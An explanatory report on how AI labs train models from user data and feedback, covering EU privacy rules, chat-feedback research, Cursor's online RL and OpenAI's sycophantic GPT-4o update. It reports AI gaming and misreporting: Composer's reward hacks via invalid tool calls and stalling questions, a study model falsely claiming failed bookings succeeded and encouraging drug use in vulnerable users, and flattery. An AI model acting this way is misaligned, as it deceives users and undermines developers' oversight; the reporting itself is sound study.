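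Most individual chats probably leave no recoverable trace, because models memorise text more readily when they see it many times. But in 2023, when Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it eventually began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. An objection works much better before training, because the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has trained on the data, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*.

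Developers can also limit each person's influence on a model in advance with differential privacy, a technique that caps the effect of each example and adds random noise during training. The technique still greatly reduces a model's capability. When Google released VaultGemma, a small model trained this way, in September 2025, it said the model was roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

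### How much the law binds in practice

European regulators have delayed products and changed what companies train on. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US, following questions from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it wanted to train its own models on members' data. Before training was due to start that November, the DPC persuaded the company to use fewer kinds of data from a shorter period and to filter out potentially sensitive material, such as trade union content. Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 after finding the company's answers about its use of personal data insufficient.

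Other reviews changed very little. In February 2025, OpenAI told the DPC about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. The regulator asked for clearer notices, and OpenAI launched the product in the EU in July, the same month as in the US. The DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to its announcement of the results (2026), and most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

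None of these episodes visibly slowed a frontier model. xAI released Grok 3, one of the strongest models of its time, in February 2025, five months after X permanently gave up the disputed European posts. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, before Meta began training on European posts. But Meta could still use posts from the rest of the world, so the missing European data is unlikely to explain much of Llama 4's weakness.

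Under the illustrative formula from the beginning, in which errors fall with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, regional limits have a small effect. Suppose Europeans supply a fifth of a developer's conversations. If the EU banned training on all those conversations, the error rate would rise by only about 2%, although the model might become noticeably worse at Estonian or at French tenancy law. If every country required consent and one user in ten agreed, the developer would lose 90% of its conversations, and the error rate would rise by about 26% unless it found substitutes. Privacy law could matter a great deal to labs that depend on chats, but only if the strictest version spread well beyond Europe.

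The DPC's most recent intervention could have a larger effect because it concerns data that is harder to replace. In its 4 December 2026 statement on AI agents and other personalised intelligence tools, the DPC said that several companies had planned to train on private messages their agents could reach, such as those in users' email accounts. After talks with the DPC, the companies promised not to. The DPC considers such training a violation of the GDPR, partly because the users' correspondents usually don't know that an agent is reading their messages.

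These messages would have shown how people negotiate, complain and change their minds over weeks, which ordinary chats rarely show. The companies' plans suggest that they expected to learn from the messages. But the restriction also reduces the advantage that a lab with millions of users has over a lab with none. A lab that instead paid volunteers for access to their inboxes would still have to deal with the rights of everyone who writes to those volunteers.

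## How much can a model learn from what users say and do?

Most public research on training with real conversations uses two open collections of chats. WildChat holds about a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. WildChat users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, while many LMSYS users tested the models with odd or badly defined requests.

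In a typical experiment, researchers take a small model that anyone can download, train it on some of these chats and compare its test scores before and after. The results range from lower scores to clearly higher ones.

### Few users say what they think

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, and that these users often hold extreme opinions. Researchers therefore look for implicit feedback in the user's next message. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

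*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses a broader count that includes any message in which a user refined or clarified a request. Such messages made up 26.5% of all user messages, or about 36% of follow-ups. Praise was again close to 1%.

Feedback is most common in long conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every follow-up in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onwards. But these conversations were much longer than WildChat's average of 2.5 turns, and a chat often runs long because the first answers failed.

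Silence is harder to interpret because a developer can't easily tell from the log alone whether a person got what they needed or gave up. In the interviews behind *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often abandoned a chat that was going badly, and some did not know they could give feedback. The feedback people did give mostly concerned the latest answer and was short-lived.

### Praise can reward the wrong answer

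Liu and colleagues compared requests that led to praise with requests that led to complaints and with random requests. In both the LMSYS and WildChat collections, the requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic. Many of those in LMSYS were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, praise more often followed a clear, demanding request that the model had handled well. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would reinforce compliance with jailbreaks as well as good answers to demanding requests.

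Complaints have a similar problem, because people also complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues turned user reactions in WildChat into 186,000 examples for training a reward model, which predicts how good people would find an answer. They found 572 complaints about justified refusals, about 0.3% of the data. Leaving those labels uncorrected reduced the reward model's accuracy at favouring proper refusals from 90% to 29%.

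### Does it help to know what the user complained about?

The result that gives the most reason for scepticism comes from an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a better one. GPT-4o-mini was given only the original request in one version, and also the old answer and the complaint in the other. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one set of answers or the other. If complaints contain useful information, the second set should produce better models.

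They tested the results on MTBench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and source of chats | MTBench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
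| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four MTBench comparisons and hurt in every WildBench one. Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't stated, which helps when a request is vague but hurts when the request is already explicit.

The stronger teacher model made a much bigger difference. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19 to 56 when the model was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen WildChat requests. Users wrote those requests, but their reactions did not contribute to the gain.

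Meta's experiment gave a similar result on general tests. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote an answer based on the user's follow-up, and training made the rewrite more likely than the original. In the second, the model wrote 64 answers to a request, and a reward model ranked them using a description of the user's tastes drawn from earlier chats.

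On AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The second method raised the model's win rate there from 20.9% to 77.9%, but the same training without the description of the user raised it to 77.0%. For the rewriting method, the follow-ups raised the win rate only from 34.7% to 35.2%. They had a larger effect when the judge estimated what a particular WildChat user would like, raising the win rate from 46.3% to 52.0%. That gain is mostly what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning.

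Jin and colleagues also report a rise in average accuracy on four reasoning tests, from 26.5% to 31.8%. No users took part in that experiment. The researchers took wrong solutions to maths problems, in which human annotators had already marked the mistakes, and generated comments that pointed to the faulty step. This shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but a lab could get the same help from annotators.

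### Using complaints as examples of what to avoid

Wang and colleagues got better results from complaints by also using the disliked answers. They took about 11,000 WildChat conversations with dissatisfied users and showed the complaints to the model they were training, which wrote new answers. They then trained the model to prefer the new answers to the ones users had disliked.

A 7-billion-parameter model's score on WildBench rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and a 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 55.1 to 58.3, so complaints can help with complex requests. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's win rate rose by nine points, but by only three after a correction for answer length, so part of the apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

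Wang and colleagues also tried an alternative method that trains the model to copy answers users liked. It cut the smaller model's WildBench score to 37.9 after two rounds. They think a fixed set of liked answers becomes outdated as the model changes.

### Self-distillation from the next message

Models are often better at fixing an answer after a complaint than at getting it right the first time. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use this gap to train models. Their method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate how it responds when it has more information. It needs no rater, reward model or stronger teacher.

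The method starts with a logged exchange that contains a request, an answer and the user's next message. The model processes the answer twice without writing anything new. The first time, it has only the request and the earlier conversation. The second time, it also has the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. Both times, the researchers record the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the old answer. They then calculate an advantage for each token:

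advantage = log p(token given context and the user's next message) − log p(token given context)

The context includes the part of the answer that comes before the token. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the token looks better in hindsight, and less likely if its advantage is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.60 before seeing the complaint and 0.66 after, while the probability of the next token, the comma that begins the unwanted explanation, fell from 0.80 to 0.04. The advantage for "YES" is log(0.66/0.60), or about +0.1, so training barely changes its probability. The advantage for the comma is log(0.04/0.80), or about −3.0,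 so training strongly reduces its probability. After training, the model is more likely to stop after the first word when someone asks for a one-word answer, even without a complaint.

An irrelevant follow-up has little effect on training. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the second question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the advantages stay close to zero. This makes the method fairly tolerant of the 82% of follow-ups that express no opinion.

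Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 conversations from a curated part of WildChat, selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. They also trained one model on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations. In the table, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, ArenaHard tests how it handles difficult requests, and MMLU-Pro tests its academic knowledge.

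| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After curated chats | After random chats | Qwen3-4B before | After curated chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

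The larger model improved on every test after training on the curated chats. Most of the gains were in style and following instructions, while academic knowledge rose by only 0.8 points. Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and code. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what the user's message implies, which would favour stronger models.

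Users' reactions were much more useful for training than the logged answers. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the old ChatGPT answers from the same conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Training on user feedback can also turn one user's preference into the default for everyone. If a user asks for a more formal email, self-distillation makes "Hey" less likely in later emails written for other users. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by splitting each message into parts. In their example, a user corrects a fact, says the answer is over the length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. Any good answer needed the correct fact and the right length, so those parts change the model's default behaviour. The analogy request goes to a separate component that decides when such an addition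 is appropriate. The poem request has no effect on training.

### AI judges can miss what users notice

Most of these experiments use AI judges to score the results. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges underestimate the value of user feedback. This is the most favourable result for user feedback, though it concerns revising answers and involved no training.

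The researchers asked a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, to improve faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. Another AI system checked whether each revision had addressed the user's objection. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

The large model gained fewer points from feedback because it could already fix most answers alone. But feedback removed a larger share of its remaining failures, 19 of 30 per 100 cases, compared with 27 of 74 for the small model. If this pattern continues, frontier models will need users less often but learn more from each useful objection.

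Next, the researchers asked an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should have chosen that revision every time. It did so 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which judges tend to like. Models are also worse at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could fix the problem without help, but in only 72% where it had needed the feedback. If this also happens in training, a lab that relies on AI judges may throw away the corrections its models most need.

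The finding also casts doubt on the disappointing WildBench scores in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, because an AI judge, GPT-4, assigned them. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not retrain those models, so nobody knows how much of the loss would disappear under a better test.

Their own figures need some caution. They used only the 47.9% of feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The rest reflected personal wishes, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe. On the real conversations, the system that checked the revisions also agreed poorly with people, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The system judged whether a revision had dealt with the feedback, which favours a model that has seen the feedback.

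A second experiment largely avoids these problems. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then wrote feedback that explained the error. The check agreed well with people in this experiment, at 0.81. This feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's from 49% to 81%. Saying only that something was wrong raised the large model's rate by about three points and the small model's by about ten.

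### Reading the mouse

Users who never complain still produce behavioral data, such as mouse movements. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid online workers as they asked chatbots about unfamiliar topics. The workers often saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred, while software tracked their mouse movements and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking.

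A reward model given only the text predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and eye movements raised its accuracy to 64%. People spent more time on answers they liked and read further into them. Mouse movements were more informative than eye movements, partly because readers have to scroll through a long answer.

The researchers then used these predictions to train eight small models. Predictions based on text alone improved the models' answers by 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, and predictions that also used mouse data improved them by 0.35. Adding eye movements made the predictions more accurate but reduced the improvement to 0.19. An AI judge scored the answers, and the study used only 695 comparisons, so the differences could change in a larger experiment.

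A large chatbot company could collect mouse movements from millions of people at almost no extra cost. But Chang and colleagues got their data from a few dozen paid workers, and a lab without customers could do the same. Either way, the method needs people continually, because someone has to read each new batch of answers while their mouse movements are recorded.

Peng and colleagues compare user reactions with paid raters more directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model only on user reactions in WildChat. On a difficult test of whether a reward model can ignore style and choose the correct answer, it scored 69.7%, while a conventional 70-billion-parameter model scored 54.0%. On another standard test, it scored 86.0% and the larger model scored 95.1%. User reactions can therefore replace much of the work of hired raters, and the reverse is presumably true.

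### Learning on the job

A model that learned continually from its users would have to choose which of each day's attempts to learn from, and its mistakes could build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this for up to a year with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, a model did 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Every night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

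When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model graded its own work with access to the customer's words, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to near its starting level by day 14, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the customer's reaction. One version scored politeness as approval. It gave the top score, for example, to an episode in which a customer wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it for trying and left. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such episodes on the first night. With a stricter version that accepted only clear verdicts, four of five runs stayed close to the best score for two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60 for reasons Kongsilp could not establish.

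In a customer-service simulation, even reading customers' reactions accurately did not help. Customers could not see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent after it used the wrong payment method or broke a rule. As a result, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so some of that fall had another cause. The models were tiny, and in the shop they learned little besides how to complete a purchase. But users can be grateful for a wrong answer whatever the size of the model. A programmer who runs the code soon knows whether it works, but someone who asks for tax advice may thank the chatbot and learn of the mistake a year later.

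### What this says about frontier models

These experiments probably underestimate the value of user feedback to frontier labs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, learning from a stronger model helped small models far more than users' complaints did. A frontier lab has no stronger model to copy, so it needs corrections from elsewhere. Users' objections would be most valuable for the errors that AI judges overlook.

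Because the logs are old, they can overstate or understate how much a model can learn from users today. Many of the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, so many of the complaints are probably out of date. Complaints about a frontier model would be rarer and probably harder to interpret, but they would point to weaknesses it still has. The logs also contain other models' answers, whereas a company with a live product can collect reactions to its current model's answers.

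*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes software that continuously trains a personal agent while its owner uses it, drawing on repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback. The software also trains more general agents on the results of their actions, such as the output of a command or a change on the screen. A lab can produce many of these results on its own computers.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments rely on AlpacaEval and WildBench, which measure how well a model answers requests in a chat. A small model that improves by three points on these tests has mostly learned to give people what they asked for. The strongest models now complete software projects and prove theorems, and the experiments leave open whether user reactions improve such abilities.

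The number of users also matters, even when the amount of data is the same. Jin and colleagues found that training on chats from 1,268 people worked better than training on chats from ten, and Peng and colleagues got better reward models from more users. A lab that asked only its own researchers to test a model would miss some of the variety of a larger group, but it could recruit 1,268 people without releasing the model to the public.

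## What happened when companies trained live products on user reactions?

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two live models on users' reactions and reports modest gains. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had to withdraw an update within days.

### Cursor Tab and the value of showing nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. The editor may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day in 2025. Programmers accept or reject suggestions as part of their work, so Cursor gets feedback without asking for it.

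Bad suggestions interrupt people. To reduce these interruptions, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, added a filter in 2022. This small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to teach the Tab model itself when to make a suggestion.

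In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model gets 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 points on average, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. The break-even point is 25%, and Cursor can move it by changing the points. For example, it would be 50% if an accepted suggestion earned 0.5 points and a rejected one lost 0.5. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

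The training method uses samples of the model's behaviour to estimate how a small change to the model would affect its average reward. That estimate is valid only for the version that produced the samples, so after every update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new model would make 790 for the same work, and they would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers benefit because the editor interrupts them less, but these figures don't show that the new model can write code that the old one couldn't.

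### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits whole projects. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes an additional stage, called "real-time RL", that uses real sessions. Cursor added this stage because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

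Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and records how they respond to its work.
2. Its software turns billions of tokens from these sessions into reward signals.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor tests the new version for serious regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of coding tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions.
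5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy, so Cursor avoids training on complaints about mistakes it has already fixed. Jackson and colleagues add that user reactions are noisy even when fresh, so each update needs a large batch. Older data would also make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

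*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To measure the value of fresh data, Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on fresh prompts scored 10.6% higher on how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on how regularly people used the characters. A lab that bought conversations instead would have to keep buying new ones to get this benefit.

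Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5 produced smaller changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If these are relative changes and 70 of every 100 edits stayed in the code before, between 71 and 72 would stay now. A company would notice the difference over millions of edits, but an individual programmer probably wouldn't.

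### How Composer got around its reward

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Composer did this in two ways, both similar to Tab's option of showing nothing and scoring zero.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally left sessions with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. For example, if success earned 1 point and failure lost 1 point, a task with a 30% chance of success would average −0.4 points, while an invalid call would score 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

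In the second, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Some such questions are useful, but the reward never encouraged Composer to stop asking and do the work. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

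Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and notice when it isn't, so their reactions to each hack help alert developers to the problem.

The second hack supports only part of this argument. Programmers who got a question instead of an edit did not correct the model, because their annoyance did not affect the reward. Cursor's staff found the problem by watching a separate statistic, and developers can monitor simulated training in the same way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company, while training its next model in simulated environments, noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor sometimes added new rewards to deal with such behaviour. Live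 use gives developers more ways to notice cheating, but they still have to look for it.

### The GPT-4o update that users preferred

OpenAI made GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in May 2024. It trained the model partly on users' choices between answers that ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues (reposted by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). The approach greatly increased the number of daily ChatGPT users.

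For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers built many versions of the model and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that users preferred the answers of one version, known as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day if they had used it.

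OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and newer data.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks ChatGPT to assess a poor business plan, and the model could give an honest answer or a flattering one.

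| Reward | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User clicks | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined, with clicks counting for 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Combined, with clicks counting for 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The primary signal always favours honesty, but once clicks count for more than a third of the total, training pushes the model towards flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams later concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

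### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The A/B test could not catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test, whether its answers are good or merely flattering. OpenAI's other pre-release tests didn't measure sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over these impressions and released HH, completing the rollout on 25 April.

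Complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. That Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Time most likely explains why the test and the public reaction differed. People may enjoy being told once that their idea is brilliant, but they trust the praise less when they hear it about every idea. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

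Restoring the March version did not fully solve the problem. Altman acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, including that one. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain all of these cases, and OpenAI says it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

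OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. Problems with a model's behaviour can now block a release even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. The company added sycophancy tests, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, notes that OpenAI also trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a reward designed specifically to reduce sycophancy.

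These changes made GPT-5 seem cold to some users, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. By December, Altman was again asking for "better use of user signals". OpenAI evidently still considered these signals valuable, at least for making ChatGPT more popular.

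### Why the two companies had such different results

Programmers soon learn whether code works, while people who ask for advice often don't learn whether it was good. This difference affected what Cursor and OpenAI could reward. Cursor measured, among other things, whether an edit stayed in the project, which partly reflects what happens after the programmer first sees it, while OpenAI's thumbs-up reward was based only on users' first impressions.

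Cursor also made small changes and checked each one, whereas OpenAI combined several changes in one update. Mistakes in Composer's training mostly wasted programmers' time, but some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were getting personal advice from GPT-4o.

Journalists investigated OpenAI's failure and interviewed its staff, but Cursor's account comes from its own engineers, who chose which results and failures to publish. Cursor may have had problems that nobody outside the company knows about.

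### Approval as a training target

Researchers had warned about this risk before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. Honest reports of the failure tended to get bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel because of the weather.

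In another setting, simulated users talked about harmful habits, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Average ratings would not reveal this, since the chatbot would behave well with 98% of users and please the rest. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect it too. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

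Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and the descriptions of the vulnerable users implied they were gullible. The experiment therefore shows that such training can produce bad behaviour, but not how often it does so with real people.

Meta found milder versions of the problem in real data when Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or continue a conversation. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when polite phrases and flattery are common, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. They also tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the clarifying question that had made it possible. Meta's reward would therefore have discouraged useful questions, whereas Cursor's had encouraged too many.

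Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They used the predictors only to help choose training examples and based the reward mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, but that reward could also be unreliable. For the twelfth version of the model, the reward model scored the new answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. After release, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned to score well on the reward model without giving answers people prefer.

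Replacing users with other judges does not remove the bias towards agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that the model of human preferences Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 sometimes scored a sycophantic answer above a more truthful one. Training for higher scores from this preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. A lab that never released a model would still have this problem if its own raters preferred answers that agreed with them.

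### Are later models less sycophantic?

Newer models still give in to users, some much more often than others. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user kept pushing for a particular answer. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. The researchers chose scenarios that were likely to cause failures, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. In 94% of the failures they identified, the problem appeared only after the model's first reply, so a test of single replies would miss it.

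An instruction to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to 7.4%. The models could evidently give honest answers already, so their sycophancy was mostly default behavior. The same instruction made them colder. In scenarios designed to test this, Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings, or overrode the user's choices, in 41.8% of conversations, up from 5.5%. An instruction that asked for warmth as well as accuracy reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder.

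*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy, though one might be expected if companies were all competing for users' approval. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that average sycophancy scores for Google's models rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0.

Users' tastes may limit how sycophantic models become. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest money, with or without advice from a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for what a person was already inclined to do than against it. When the researchers made it even more sycophantic, people rated it less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's A/B test, but people may like some agreement and dislike a lot of it. If so, user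 feedback would push models towards moderate flattery but not beyond it.

### Do satisfied users mean a more capable model?

User satisfaction can rise for many reasons other than greater ability. A model can become faster or friendlier, interrupt users less often at bad moments, or make mistakes that are harder to notice.

In the most direct evidence from a frontier lab, people who worked on GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that users loved early versions trained heavily on user signals, but that these versions improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. The people quoted were anonymous and gave no scores, so a small gain is still possible. OpenAI was meanwhile making progress on hard questions with reasoning models, which spend more time working through a problem. The first of these, o1, came out in September 2024.

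Meta's characters show that a model can become more engaging while becoming less capable. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. But the last version before the launch was already much worse at some tasks than Llama 3.1, the model Meta started from. It scored 50.5 on a test of difficult maths problems, down from 68.0, and 66.6 on a programming test, down from 86.0. Training the model to be good company probably caused this loss. Public users did not cause it, because Meta had relied mainly on internal testing and annotators until then.

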